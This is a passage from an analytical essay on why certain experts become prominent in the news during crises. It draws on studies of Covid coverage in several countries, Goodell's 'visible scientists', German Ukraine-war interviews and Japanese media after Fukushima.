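During Covid, governments had people whose job was to explain the disease to the public. Governments and their administrations accounted for 41 per cent of references in the German press, and much of the scientific explanation in television coverage also came from people with official roles.

Kedar and Brüggemann (2025), in *The Rise of Pandemic Pundits*, compared 27 newscasts from Germany, Israel and the United States. The sample covered three channels in each country at three moments in early 2020: the first confirmed case, the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic, and the first major lockdown decision. The researchers timed everyone who spoke in each newscast's opening items on the event, a total of about four hours of video.

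| Share of airtime (%) | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 67.1 | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Politicians and government officials | 20.0 | 15.8 | 9.9 |
| Scientists and doctors | 6.4 | 4.6 | 11.4 |
| Citizens | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Others | 2.1 | 0.8 | 5.3 |

American scientists got about twice the share of scientists in the other two countries, and slightly more than American politicians. But official advisers to the government accounted for 89 per cent of the American scientists' share, and hospital doctors for 2 per cent. The most prominent advisers were Anthony Fauci, who headed the federal institute for infectious diseases and had advised seven presidents, and Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House coronavirus task force.

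In Germany, virologists and microbiologists got half of the scientists' airtime, and some spoke from their own research institutes. In Israel, health ministry officials and other health authorities got 87 per cent of politicians' airtime. The most prominent was the ministry's director general, Moshe Bar Siman Tov. He had studied economics and had no scientific standing, but his post gave him a leading voice on the epidemic.

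These percentages are based on very little airtime. The American scientists spoke for about eight minutes, the Germans for five and the Israelis for four. American scientists without an advisory role spoke for less than a minute combined. Christian Drosten, one of the two scientists at the top of the German press coverage, did not appear in the German sample. Two of the three moments were official announcements, which would favour officials in any country. The American figure is lopsided enough to take seriously, but the comparison between countries is only suggestive.

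### Counts from Australia and Britain

A much larger Australian count suggests the same thing. *The most prominent voices of the COVID-19 pandemic revealed* (Streem and the Australian Science Media Centre, 2020) counted stories about the virus in the country's major newspapers and news websites from the first outbreak in China until the end of May 2020.

| Person | Role | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Morrison | Prime minister | 11,294 |
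| Brendan Murphy | Chief medical officer | 2,706 |
| Sally McManus | Trade union leader | 308 |
| Tony Bartone | President of the Australian Medical Association | 288 |
| Raina MacIntyre | Professor of global biosecurity | 252 |
| Norman Swan | Doctor and broadcaster | 207 |

Murphy appeared in almost eleven times as many stories as MacIntyre, the most prominent academic in the country. The governor of the central bank, also an official, was the only person in the top 20 who was neither a politician nor a public health expert.

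Among academics, relevant expertise did help. Nine of the ten the media quoted most were medical experts. The tenth, a retail marketing specialist, was presumably quoted because shoppers were emptying supermarket shelves. This fits the idea of a threshold and a ranking, in which Murphy's government post put him far above the academics.

Evidence from British television seems at first to favour office-holders less. *Expert voices in the news reporting of the coronavirus pandemic* (Morani, Cushion and colleagues, 2022) analysed five evening news programmes from 14 April to 10 May 2020, during the national lockdown. Of the 2,300 sources who spoke, 20.5 per cent were politicians and 9.5 per cent were experts. Of the 219 expert appearances, 138 were by health and biomedical researchers with no advisory role, 59 were by members of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the committee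 that advised the government, and 22 were by academics from other fields.

Independent researchers therefore spoke more than twice as often as the government's advisers, but mostly about different subjects. They explained vaccines, treatments and contact tracing, and only 5.8 per cent of their appearances came in items about the government's response, compared with 20.3 per cent for SAGE members. SAGE members also often appeared next to ministers at the daily press briefings. Morani and colleagues describe the advisers as "primary definers", a term in media research for sources who establish what an issue is about, so that everyone else has to respond to their version. A count of appearances does not measure this advantage.

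Experts questioned government decisions in 61 of the 219 appearances. The advisers did so in 19 per cent of their appearances, usually by implication, compared with 29 per cent for the independent health researchers. The difference between channels was much larger, with experts questioning policy in 31 of 47 appearances on Channel 4 and 7 of 57 on the BBC. Both channels used government advisers for about a quarter of their expert appearances and had the same politicians to report on. As with the *Guardian* in 2008, editors seem to have kept to the range of official opinion by default, though some chose to go beyond it.

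### How a committee makes a public figure

Brostrøm already ran a health agency and Murphy already held a national medical post when Covid arrived. Governments also created new positions or activated existing committees during the emergency, and these could make a researcher a public figure within weeks.

The government first selects some scientists for an advisory committee, usually for their expertise and often because officials have worked with them before. Ministers then say their decisions rest on the committee's advice, which gives reporters a reason to interview its members. Some members appear at televised briefings, where millions of people see them and every newsroom gets the same usable clips. A reporter who needs an expert can then call someone viewers recognise and introduce them by their committee role. Italy's technical and scientific committee made some of its members well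 known in much the same way.

Appointment alone is not enough to give an expert public authority. The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) had dozens of participants, and the government didn't publish their names until early May 2020. Most never became widely known. The best-known were officials who regularly stood beside ministers at the Covid briefings, such as the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, and the chief medical officer for England, Chris Whitty. The briefings probably made them more visible than their role in SAGE did.

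Committees also make it hard to separate official position from scientific standing. If a government appoints eminent researchers to a committee and reporters then quote its members, the experts in the news will have strong publication records even if no reporter checked them. This could explain some of the strong records that Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues found among German Covid experts. Reporters would then have depended on the government to choose competent experts.

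Former officials can keep their public authority after leaving office. David King, one of the most prominent critics on British television, told Channel 4 that spending cuts had left the country unprepared. He was an emeritus professor of physical chemistry, not an epidemiologist, but he had been the government's chief scientific adviser in the 2000s. In May 2020 he set up a rival panel of scientists called Independent SAGE, whose name gave it some of the original's authority. Israel's Keshet 12 channel relied on Gabi Barabash, a former professor of medicine who had been director general of the health ministry.

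### No obvious office, divided officials and blame

Official position explains the first weeks of Covid well. Governments were taking most of the important decisions, they had the data, and nearly every country had a chief medical officer or agency head ready to speak. It is much less useful for a risk that no one is clearly responsible for, because it doesn't predict who will fill the gap when officials leave one. In the banking crisis, the Treasury, the central bank and the financial regulator shared responsibility and had reasons to be careful in public. City analysts and journalists filled much of the gap. A parliamentary committee later described Robert Peston, the BBC's business editor, as "the key commentator on the banking crisis". Something similar happened in Israel, where scientists got little airtime in the Covid newscasts and a few health reporters appeared in every broadcast,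 mixing news with their own commentary.

Indexing accounts more easily for cases where officials disagree, because it implies that the news will carry both sides. At a White House briefing in March 2020, Donald Trump promoted a malaria drug as a treatment for Covid and said his confidence was "just a feeling". Fauci replied that doctors giving the drug to patients should also collect data on whether it was safe and effective. Both men were speaking at the briefing because of their posts. The disagreement probably made Fauci more newsworthy than an adviser who repeated the president's line, but official position gives no reason to expect viewers to believe one man over the other.

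In Britain, some doubts about policy reached the news through official channels. On 5 May 2020, Sky News showed Jenny Harries, the deputy chief medical officer for England, answering questions from the chair of the House of Commons health committee about the lack of community testing. She said that with unlimited capacity the government might have chosen "a slightly different approach". Because Parliament had asked the question, reporters could cover the doubt without raising it themselves.

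This explanation held, at least at first, in what might seem its hardest case, when the experts themselves are blamed. Bankers were unpopular in 2008, but their posts remained an advantage for at least the first six weeks. The government and the main opposition both wanted to save the banks, and nobody in power was offering a different set of experts. The banks' share of newspaper content fell only gradually over the following years. This suggests that blame removes insiders slowly unless an influential group wants someone else to replace them, though the evidence is thin because the radio study ended within weeks of the rescue.

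Rank is also a poor guide to which office-holders people hear. In the American newscasts, Health Secretary Alex Azar appeared only briefly, while Fauci, who worked several levels below him, was the most prominent scientist. Israel's health minister, Yaakov Litzman, did not appear in the sample, and his director general spoke for the ministry.

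## The case for media skill and earlier fame

Journalists may also pick experts because they answer the phone, speak clearly, give quotable answers and are already known. Rae Goodell made the classic case for this in *The Visible Scientists* (1977), which began as a Stanford doctoral dissertation. She asked 24 people, most of them science writers, which scientists were the most visible, according to *NRC takes a closer look at plutonium recycling*, a 1975 Physics Today news report that also covers the dissertation.

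Their answers gave her 39 names. Nineteen of the 24 named Barry Commoner, a biologist and environmental campaigner, and 14 named Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who warned of overpopulation. Nobody else got more than ten votes, and 21 of the 39 got only two or three.

After 95 interviews, Goodell described the visible scientists as "knowledgeable, articulate, dramatic, persistent and sophisticated about press operations". Her book gives a slightly different list of five traits. As Joubert, Guenther and colleagues summarise it in *‘Pandem-icons’*, visible scientists are articulate and controversial, have a colourful image and a credible reputation, and work on hot topics.

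Most of them had made their scientific careers before they became public figures, which fits the idea that standing helps a scientist past a threshold. Once in the news, they spoke mainly about policy, and more for themselves than for any scientific body. Nichols pointed out in a review, *The public perception of science*, that none of the seven scientists at the centre of the book worked in industry. That may be because a company chemist usually needs permission to attack government policy on television.

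### What journalists need from an expert

Some experts miss the chance to gain public authority because they refuse to be named in the press. Dunwoody (2014), in *The Visible Scientist*, recalls interviewing a flu researcher when she was a young science writer in Texas. He gave her sound advice on avoiding infection but refused to let her print his name because his colleagues would disapprove. She dropped the story because it made little sense to attribute advice about handwashing to an anonymous virologist.

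Journalists want sources who are available at short notice and not too nervous, according to earlier research summarised in *Expertise as contingency-reduction* (Krause and Gilles, 2026). They also want sources who know the subject, belong to a prestigious institution, speak directly, are willing to predict and don't add too many qualifications. *The State of Science Reporting in Today's Digital Media Landscape* (Dudo, Anderson and Bunshee, 2024) surveyed users of SciLine, an American service that finds scientists for reporters. Journalists most valued its help in finding relevant and responsive experts.

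Broadcasters prefer convenient experts, and this affects who gets on air. According to *Women Experts and British Broadcast News*, flagship British news programmes in the early 2010s used four times as many male experts as female experts. Many of the women surveyed feared seeming pushy if they put themselves forward. Broadcast journalists said that women needed persuading, so men were easier to recruit.

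Pitching stories to reporters seems to help less than many academics assume. *International Relations Scholars, the Media, and the Dilemma of Consensus* (2025) reports a 2019 survey of more than 1,000 journalists who cover foreign policy, which found no evidence that they cite scholars because those scholars promoted their own work. The journalists turned to academics especially for background, so many experts who help with a story probably never appear in it.

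Krause and Gilles studied what interviewers ask experts for on air. They examined *Tagesthemen* and *Heute Journal*, the two evening news magazines on German public television, from two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 until two weeks after its first anniversary. Experts appeared 335 times, mostly in short clips. Krause and Gilles focused on 37 longer interviews with 20 university academics, most of them political scientists or historians.

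The presenters mainly wanted to know what was happening, what it meant for people in Germany and what would happen next. Ten days before the invasion, one of them asked the military historian Sönke Neitzel for his "gut feeling" about whether there would be a war. Others asked what Vladimir Putin was thinking. Although historians gave about a quarter of the interviews, the presenters rarely asked about the past. Most of the presenters' questions were not about Ukraine or Eastern Europe as such.

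The academics rarely mentioned research in their answers. They ruled out some outcomes, described scenarios and sometimes said which was more likely. In April 2022 Neitzel told viewers not to expect a return to normal. He thought the best case was a ceasefire within weeks that left the conflict unresolved, but that Russia might also pause for a few months and then launch another major offensive. Krause and Gilles call this "contingency-reduction", narrowing the range of possible futures without claiming to know which one will happen.

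Media skill is different from research skill, and the leading specialist on one part of a subject may be bad at it. A generalist who can sort the possibilities in three minutes will often suit a presenter better. But the experts did not have to fake certainty. The day after the invasion began, the political scientist Carlo Masala told *Tagesthemen* that he was curious to see what would happen, and the programme had him back two days later.

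### The most visible Covid scientist in 16 countries

Joubert and colleagues tested whether the traits Goodell identified still described visible scientists during Covid. For each of 16 countries, they chose the scientist they judged most visible in 2020, using media diaries they had kept, local knowledge and, in some cases, searches of Google Trends or a news database. They then checked each scientist against 12 characteristics from the research literature, including Goodell's.

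The 16 scientists had a mean age of 59, and only two were under 50. Thirteen were men. Before the pandemic, ten held high-profile positions but only six had a high media profile, though all had appeared in the media at least occasionally. Most communicated well and gave the media a lot of their time. In February 2021 the Danish epidemiologist Lone Simonsen reported spending 20 hours a week on media work. Each scientist matched at least eight of the 12 characteristics, fully or partly, and Joubert and colleagues conclude that the pandemic did not much change the phenomenon of visible scientists.

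The study has no comparison group of equally qualified scientists who did not become famous, so it cannot show what made the 16 scientists famous. Suppose that 14 of them were good speakers. If 14 in every 16 senior virologists speak well, then speaking well made no difference to who became famous, but if only two in 16 do, it probably made a large difference. Joubert and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that checking scientists chosen for their visibility against criteria of visibility "implicitly confirms these criteria".

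The same gap makes it hard to compare office with earlier fame. Ten of the 16 held high-profile positions and six were already famous, but very few scientists have a high media profile in a normal year. If one in a hundred did, famous scientists were over-represented by a factor of more than 37. High-profile positions may be more or less common than that, depending on which positions count.

Some of the traits may also result from visibility. At least seven of the scientists won prizes for communicating during the pandemic, and juries are unlikely to give such prizes to people they haven't heard of. Anyone who does several interviews a day for months will probably start to look confident on camera.

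The individual cases are more useful than the totals because they show different routes to prominence. Salim Abdool Karim, an epidemiologist, was well known among specialists, but the South African public got to know him only after the government appointed him to an advisory committee in early 2020. Atila Iamarino, the youngest of the 16 at 37, was already known across Brazil for explaining science on a popular YouTube channel. Horacio Arruda became the most visible scientist in Canada even though he kept his distance from the media, so enthusiasm for interviews can't be essential.

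### Who appeared in Italian newspapers

*When scientific experts come to be media stars*, by Federico Neresini and colleagues, has the advantage of being quantitative. The researchers collected about 214,000 articles that mentioned Covid from eight leading Italian newspapers in 2020 and 2021. Software picked out personal names and checked them against databases of scientific publications, which left 774 scientists. About 25,550 of the articles named at least one of them.

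Neresini and colleagues report that the top 25 scientists accounted for half of this coverage. That figure is slightly too high, because they added up each person's articles, so an article that named two of the 25 counted twice. But the 25 were only 3 per cent of the 774, so the coverage was very concentrated even if the true share is closer to 40 per cent.

Neresini and colleagues explain it with a two-stage model. In the first stage, people acquire credentials that lead society to see them as potential experts. These can be academic training, a regular public post, a post created for the emergency, experience of treating patients or personal experience of the illness. In the second stage, which they call the "media sieve", journalists choose among these people by their own criteria. They prefer experts who reply quickly, are already in their contacts, have been in the media before, can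 be brief and fit the newspaper's editorial line. The researchers call the model evolutionary because the experts best adapted to the media survive there.

The model resembles the threshold and ranking described earlier, with more ways of passing the threshold. It is also hard to prove wrong, because if any quality that keeps an expert in the news counts as being well adapted, the best adapted survive by definition. The study measured official posts, earlier coverage and citation records, but not how quickly experts returned calls or how clearly they spoke. Its evidence for media skill is mostly that the factors it did measure leave a lot unexplained.

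| Expert | Articles, 2010–2019 | Covid articles, 2020–2021 | h-index | Institutional post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silvio Brusaferro | 14 | 1,031 | 24 | Yes |
| Walter Ricciardi | 394 | 936 | 43 | Yes |
| Anthony Fauci | 60 | 921 | 192 | Yes |
| Gianni Rezza | 113 | 908 | 11 | Yes |
| Franco Locatelli | 83 | 778 | 91 | Yes |
| Roberto Burioni | 227 | 772 | 26 | No |
| Fabrizio Pregliasco | 174 | 770 | 19 | No |
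| Massimo Galli | 84 | 738 | 55 | No |
| Andrea Crisanti | 8 | 733 | 62 | No |
| Matteo Bassetti | 18 | 607 | 61 | No |

The top five experts all had institutional posts, and the next five were academics and hospital doctors without one. This strongly supports the explanation based on official position, although only six articles separate fifth and sixth place.

Burioni and Brusaferro reached the top ten in very different ways. Burioni, a virologist, became famous in 2017 by defending compulsory childhood vaccination, and his attacks on anti-vaccine campaigners gave Italian the word "burionism". He was a regular on talk shows and social media long before Covid. Brusaferro had appeared in 14 articles in ten years, but he ran the national health institute and later spoke for the government's scientific committee, and he appeared in 1,031 articles in two years. He was also the only one of the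 top 25 whom all eight newspapers cited frequently. Most of the others appeared much more often in some papers than in others.

Joubert and colleagues chose Burioni as Italy's most visible scientist, although Brusaferro appeared in a third more newspaper articles. A case can be made for either man. Burioni was probably more prominent on television and online, and people may remember a combative personality better than a spokesman who reads out infection rates. Newspaper counts favour officials because so many articles mention them only in passing.

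Neresini and colleagues conclude that earlier media presence helped, whatever the reason for it. Alberto Zangrillo, for example, was known as former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi's personal doctor. The researchers note that more than a quarter of the top 25 were already highly visible before the pandemic. But fame was not a requirement, since 11 of the 25 had appeared in fewer than 20 articles in the whole decade.

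Among the 25, the rank correlation between coverage before the pandemic and coverage during it is about 0.33, which could be due to chance in such a small group. It rises to 0.52 without two scientists who served as government ministers and were in the news for other reasons. Earlier fame therefore seems to have helped somewhat, even among people who had all become prominent.

Scientific standing did not predict who got the most coverage within this group. The correlation between h-index and share of coverage was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship. Nino Cartabellotta, for example, had an h-index of 1 and appeared in 522 articles.

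Scientific standing still seems to have counted for something in Italy. The median h-index of the 25 was 39, higher than the median of 32.5 for the biomedical experts in the German Covid coverage. Most of the group had good scientific records, but a few did very well without them. The invented example of the six scientists had a similar pattern.

The researchers also divided the two years into nine periods, based on changes in the government's Covid rules, and ranked the top 25 in each. Scientists who were prominent in the first period, which ended when the national lockdown began in March 2020, mostly stayed prominent. They included Burioni, Brusaferro, Ricciardi, Galli and Fauci. Officials had the steadiest coverage, but the differences in trend between types of expert were not statistically significant.

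Other experts gained and lost media attention with events. Antonella Viola and Pier Luigi Lopalco both regained it without having become better scientists or speakers. Viola, an immunologist, appeared little in the first two periods, became more prominent in the summer of 2020 and then faded. She returned to the news in 2021 after receiving anonymous threats. Lopalco, an epidemiologist who had joined the regional government of Puglia, lost attention and then regained it when he resigned in a dispute.

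### How one quotation leads to the next

An expert who has been quoted once is more likely to be quoted again. The first quotation gives other reporters the expert's name and shows them that the expert returns calls and can say something usable. AHCJ's *During COVID-19 pandemonium, be sure to vet your sources*, advice from an American association of health journalists, tells reporters to look up where and how often a possible source has already appeared. That check is sensible, but it also favours people who have already been in the media. The expert also gets better with practice, and the audience begins to recognise the face.

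To see the effect of earlier quotations, suppose two equally good experts start with 20 and 2, and each expert's total doubles every week. The last row shows what happens if the lesser-known expert also has an official post that brings 40 extra quotations at the start.

| Total quotations | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known expert | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
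| Unknown expert | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Unknown expert with a post | 42 | 84 | 168 | 336 | 672 |

Quotations of both experts grow at the same rate, so the ratio stays at ten to one, but the known expert's lead grows from 18 quotations to 288. With the post at the beginning, the unknown expert instead finishes with more than twice as many quotations as the known one, without any further help and without being any better on air.

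Space in the news is limited, so quotations soon have to stop doubling. If reporters keep choosing experts in proportion to their past quotations, each expert's share will then stay roughly the same. The early weeks of a shock therefore strongly affect who is quoted later.

Growth in the Italian newspapers was much less regular than this. Zangrillo went from 247 articles in ten years to 346 in two, a rise of 40 per cent. Burioni's total more than tripled, while Crisanti's grew about 92-fold. Part of this contrast comes from looking only at the top 25, because somebody who started with eight articles had to grow enormously to get onto the list. Even so, others could clearly overcome a head start from earlier fame. The people who were prominent in the first weeks of 2020 stayed prominent, which fits the example better, but those who held posts kept them throughout and would have had steady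 coverage anyway.

Evidence on fame in general has the same ambiguity. In *Only 15 Minutes?*, van de Rijt, Shor and colleagues (2013) tracked the names of all kinds of people, from athletes to judges, in about 2,200 English-language newspapers and news sites. In the *New York Times*, about 60 per cent of the coverage of named people went to 1 per cent of the names. Minor fame usually vanished within a year or two, while major fame was stable. Among names with at least 100 mentions in 2008, those already in the news three years earlier received 96 per cent of the coverage.

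But one earlier mention was enough to count, so the 96 per cent includes people who had been almost unknown. Brusaferro would quite possibly pass the same test. Van de Rijt and colleagues also note that processes other than self-reinforcement can produce such an unequal distribution. A chief justice, for example, stays in the news because courts keep deciding cases, whether or not reporters are used to the name.

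Their explanation for why newsrooms reuse names does fit an attention shock well. Reporters have little time to find new sources, keep meeting the same people on their beats and fear that an untested source will perform badly. All three pressures get worse when a dangerous new virus fills the news and programmes need experts the same day.

Social media, rather than a newspaper or a government, can first bring an expert to public attention. Early in the pandemic Eric Feigl-Ding, an epidemiologist who had worked on nutrition and chronic disease, posted an alarmed tweet about how fast the new coronavirus could spread. His followers rose from about 2,000 to more than 109,000, and CNN interviewed him as a "Public Health Expert, Harvard University". AHCJ complained that he had no background in infectious disease and that many of his tweets were misleading or exaggerated. CNN's label was accurate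 but did not show which part of public health he had worked on.

Repeated choices can also preserve an imbalance unrelated to who is best. Reporters tend to return to experts they have talked to before, and those experts tend to be men, according to the research newsletter *How gender affects sources' attitudes toward interviews*. In the eight German health debates, journalists went back to women about as often as to men, so the imbalance seems to arise mainly when they first choose whom to call, and equal treatment afterwards does not correct it.

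Newsrooms have some choice over which experts appear. AHCJ advises reporters to avoid experts who have already appeared often, since there is nearly always somebody else to ask. The two German programmes covered the same war for similar audiences, yet *Heute Journal* used only six academics for its 17 longer interviews, while *Tagesthemen* used 16 for its 20. All five of the longer interviews with women were on *Tagesthemen*.

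## The case for outsiders when insiders are blamed: Fukushima

Scientific standing, an official post and a name that reporters know all help an expert at the start of a shock. But when experts have promised that a disaster would not happen, those in the highest posts often made the promise. If the disaster happens, these advantages can count against them, and the public has a reason to listen to whoever disagreed.

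Experts from the City of London kept appearing on British radio in 2008, even though people blamed the banks. Nuclear engineers in Japan found it harder to keep their public authority after the Fukushima accident in 2011. One reason may be that anyone can see that a reactor building has exploded, whereas few listeners can tell whether a statement about bank capital was wrong.

### How critics can gain from a disaster

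The process starts when events contradict a reassurance. One mistake need not ruin an expert, but it makes people ask why the expert was wrong. Reporters and campaigners then look for ties that could suggest a motive, such as research grants from the industry or seats on official committees. Once people know about these ties, they can take each new reassurance to mean either that the danger is small or that the speaker is protecting somebody.

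People then start to care more about an expert's independence than their rank. Someone who can't check the physics can still ask what an expert stands to lose by telling the truth. A junior researcher whose career suffered because he criticised the industry does better on this test than an industry-funded professor. But the test is only about honesty, and an honest critic can still be wrong about how much radiation is dangerous.

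The sociologist Gil Eyal argues more broadly in *The Crisis of Expertise* (2019) that people rely on experts more than ever and also distrust them more, rather than having simply stopped believing in science. In his account, the trouble centres on the science that governments use to make rules. Questions about safe limits mix facts with choices about who should bear a risk, and officials often have to answer them before the research is done. A government that presents its choice as purely scientific draws its scientists into the dispute. Opponents then find scientists of their own, and each side attacks the other's independence.

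The argument over Japanese schoolyards fits this account well. In April 2011 the education ministry allowed children to use schoolyards where they might receive up to 20 millisieverts of radiation a year. An average person gets two or three from natural sources, and the normal Japanese limit for the public was 1 millisievert on top of that. After an accident, however, international guidance allowed anything from 1 to 20. Choosing a number in that range means weighing a small possible increase in cancer against closed schools and abandoned homes. Radiologists can estimate the increase, but their research cannot determine how much of it parents should accept.

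### The first days on television

At first the accident did little to raise the public standing of nuclear power's critics. Mamoru Ito, a media scholar at Waseda University, surveyed the first week of Japanese television coverage and discussed it in an interview with McNeill (*Truth to Power*, 2013). He found only one anti-nuclear expert, Yuko Fujita, who said on Fuji TV on the afternoon of 11 March that a meltdown was possible, and who did not appear on the channel again.

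According to Ito, before the accident another network, TBS, sometimes invited experts from an anti-nuclear group, always with a pro-nuclear guest for balance. The range of experts therefore seems to have narrowed during the emergency.

NHK, the public broadcaster, was the only station with nuclear specialists among its journalists. But several studies summarised in *Tracing Individual Perceptions of Media Credibility in Post-3.11 Japan* (2020) argue that NHK relied on the government and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), instead of independent experts.

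On 12 March a hydrogen explosion wrecked the building around the first reactor. A local station showed the footage two minutes later. Ito says NHK and two commercial networks waited an hour and ten minutes, then showed it at the same time and gave almost the same explanation, that workers had released vapour on purpose. He suspects the networks had an agreement but says he can't prove it. They may all have been waiting for an official to explain the footage.

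The word "meltdown" caused a longer dispute. A former Tokyo bureau chief of the *New York Times* recalls in *Media Coverage of Fukushima, Ten Years Later* (2021) that his newspaper began using the word within hours of the explosion. Almost all the outside experts thought a melting core was the only realistic source of the hydrogen. NHK and the national dailies avoided the word until mid-May, when TEPCO and the industry ministry admitted that three reactors had melted down in March. Some Japanese journalists called him to complain that he was using it without the ministry's permission.

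Takahashi (2016), who covered the accident for a Japanese news agency, gives a milder account in *Reporting Risk*. He says the mainstream media did discuss a possible meltdown. Both accounts could be true, since a newspaper can report that a meltdown is possible while refusing to say that one has happened. But Takahashi also says broadcasters hired commentators who fully supported the government. When he wrote an article quoting experts on possible harm to health, his editor rejected it because it might cause panic.

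TEPCO's admission in May 2011 that meltdowns had occurred presumably made everyone who had used the word "meltdown" in March more credible. It also gave the public a reason to distrust the commentators who had played down the danger.

### "Scholars who serve the government"

The government's main spokesman, Yukio Edano, kept saying that the radiation would have no immediate effect on health. He later told parliament that he had said so seven times, five of them about food and drink. In *Risk Communication for Radiation Hazards*, a chapter of a review published ten years after the accident, Sekiya thinks the phrase was not wrong if Edano was mainly concerned with the later effects of low doses that add up over time, rather than those of a short, high dose. But over time people came to think it meant that harm would come later, which probably prolonged their anxiety.

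Other official statements were wrong. *TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Disaster and Social Media* (Saito, 2012) lists several, including claims that the reactors would never explode and that heavy plutonium particles would not travel far. Saito, an internet researcher with a small child, argues that people could not understand how the authorities could be so certain about uncertain things.

Critics called academics who repeated the reassurances *goyo gakusha*. The term originally meant a scholar in the government's employ, but by 2011 it meant something closer to "government bootlicker". A website listed the academics who supposedly deserved the name. On Twitter, the two sides called each other "safety trolls" and "danger trolls".

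According to Osamu Sakura of the University of Tokyo, whom Sekiya quotes, people first lost confidence because a plant that experts had repeatedly called safe had a severe accident. They lost more when nuclear engineers went on television to say that everything was all right. Radiation specialists and doctors then gave much the same message and told people not to make a fuss. In Sakura's view, this shifted responsibility from TEPCO and the government to the public.

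The radiologists had not designed or approved the plant, but their reassurances sounded like those of the people who had. Two of them, Shunichi Yamashita and Noboru Takamura of Nagasaki University, became advisers to Fukushima prefecture right after the accident and toured it giving lectures. They told residents that they need not worry about their health if they took steps to avoid swallowing or inhaling radioactive material. On the day of Takamura's first lecture, someone asked him whether he was a *goyo gakusha*, a scholar who serves the government's interests.

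On 25 March, residents of Iitate, a village outside the original evacuation zone, heard a lecture that stressed safety. Just over two weeks later, the government announced that it would evacuate the whole village. The evacuation was meant to limit the dose over a full year, so the two messages did not strictly contradict each other, but villagers understandably felt misled.

Financial ties fit the theory less well. Takashi Uesugi, a freelance journalist, told McNeill that the power companies had spent at least 70 billion yen on advertising in one year, and that he lost regular radio work after he called this bribery of the media. The former *New York Times* bureau chief saw no direct evidence that money influenced the national newspapers, which depend more on subscriptions. He thinks reporters stayed close to the official account because they relied on the ministries for access.

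The website also listed academics without evidence of funding. According to Sekiya, it listed them for saying that people should not overestimate the risk from radiation. The people who ran it therefore seem to have inferred a conflict of interest from a scientist's conclusion. By that standard, an independent scientist who measured the radiation and found little danger would look as compromised as a paid one.

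### Koide and Kodama

Hiroaki Koide gained the kind of authority the theory predicts. He had called for abolishing nuclear power for about four decades and was still an assistant professor at Kyoto University's reactor institute. According to Chico Harlan (2011) of the *Washington Post*, he spent his career helping with anti-nuclear lawsuits and lecturing to small civic groups, and a book he published in 1992 sold 3,000 copies.

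His new book, *Genpatsu no uso* ("The Lie of Nuclear Power"), came out on 1 June 2011. It had sold more than 200,000 copies by 10 July, according to The Japan Times' *Snapshot of current thought* (2011), nearly 70 times as many as the earlier book. His translators, who plainly admire him, compare his crowds to a pop star's in their introduction to Koide (2011), *The Truth About Nuclear Power*. They say he became a fixture in newspapers and on major television stations for the first time.

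On 23 May a committee of the upper house of parliament invited Koide to speak. He argued that the government had acted on optimistic assumptions throughout. It had ordered people within 3 kilometres of the plant to evacuate, then those within 10 and then those within 20, and had called each order a precaution.

Koide's low rank now made him more credible to his admirers, who believed he had been held back for his honesty. He had also worked with radioactive materials for decades, so he offered his audience both independence and technical knowledge.

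Readers may also have bought the book because they already agreed with it. Physics Today's *Japan's nuclear crisis spawns bestsellers* (2011) reports that publishers were bringing out more than one book a day on nuclear power. The views in these books were four to one against it, about the same ratio as in opinion polls. Sales figures can't show whether trust in Koide turned people against nuclear power or resulted from their opposition to it.

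Tatsuhiko Kodama had a much higher rank. He was a professor at the University of Tokyo, the country's most prestigious university, and ran its Radioisotope Center. On 27 July he testified to a committee of the lower house. Nature's *Tatsuhiko Kodama* (2011) describes how he began calmly and ended by shouting at the politicians. He asked what they were doing while 70,000 people could not go home.

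The video had more than 200,000 views on YouTube within a few days, according to Asahi Shimbun's *Professor's anger at lawmakers creates buzz on Internet*. Kodama, a doctor and an expert on radiation inside the body, had made seven trips to Minamisoma, a city near the plant, to help with decontamination. He told the committee that this work was illegal because the law did not allow him to carry the radioactive waste back to Tokyo by car.

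One viewer wrote that they were "deeply moved" that the University of Tokyo had a professor like him. Rank evidently still mattered to this viewer, and an unknown lecturer shouting the same words would probably have had a smaller audience.

An insider had made a similar protest three months earlier. Toshiso Kosako, also a professor at the University of Tokyo, was advising the cabinet on the accident. On 29 April, at an emotional press conference, he resigned over the 20-millisievert limit for schoolyards. He said that very few of Japan's about 84,000 nuclear plant workers received that much in a year, and that he could not accept it for small children.

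Sekiya lists the two protests among the reasons the government later set a target of 1 millisievert a year, but the education ministry had already announced that goal for schools two months before Kodama spoke. Both men had been close to the establishment and spoke in parliamentary buildings, where reporters were bound to notice. They and Koide gained authority by breaking with the official message, but parliament gave Koide and Kodama their most prominent platform. Official position can therefore help a critic if some officials want the criticism heard.

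### What Hayano's rise shows

Ryugo Hayano was a particle physicist at the University of Tokyo who led an antimatter experiment at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. He was neither a nuclear-industry insider nor an anti-nuclear campaigner. According to *Insistence on Gathering Real Data Confirms Low Radiation Exposures* (Normile, 2013), he began watching online data from a radiation monitor near the plant on 11 March. Early on 13 March he tweeted a simple graph of the spike at the time of the explosion. He then asked his followers basic questions, such as how to measure radiation inside the body, and explained the answers.

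Normile reports that he went from 3,000 followers to 150,000 in less than a week. Saito reports that he passed 20,000 by the end of 12 March and had more than 130,000 in September 2012. Either 150,000 is a little high or he later lost some followers. Slides by Hayano (2016) reproduce part of a 2014 ranking of scientists on Twitter, which places him just below an account with 135,000, so Saito's 130,000 looks about right for later years. His audience grew at least fortyfold by either count.

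Hayano's growth in followers fits the case for media skill better than the discrediting of insiders, because most of it came before Japanese viewers had much reason to distrust the scientists on television. He gained his first 17,000 or so followers on the day of the first explosion, when people urgently needed someone who could explain radiation figures, and he was quick and clear.

Hayano was also filling a gap that better-qualified people had left. He told Normile that he kept expecting someone more suitable to take over. *Public anxiety, trust, and the role of mediators in communicating risk* (Tateno and Yokoyama, 2013) reports that the Meteorological Society of Japan made its members refrain from publishing their own fallout forecasts, which may be one reason few stepped in. The government had a computer system that could predict where the radiation would spread, but was slow to release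 the predictions.

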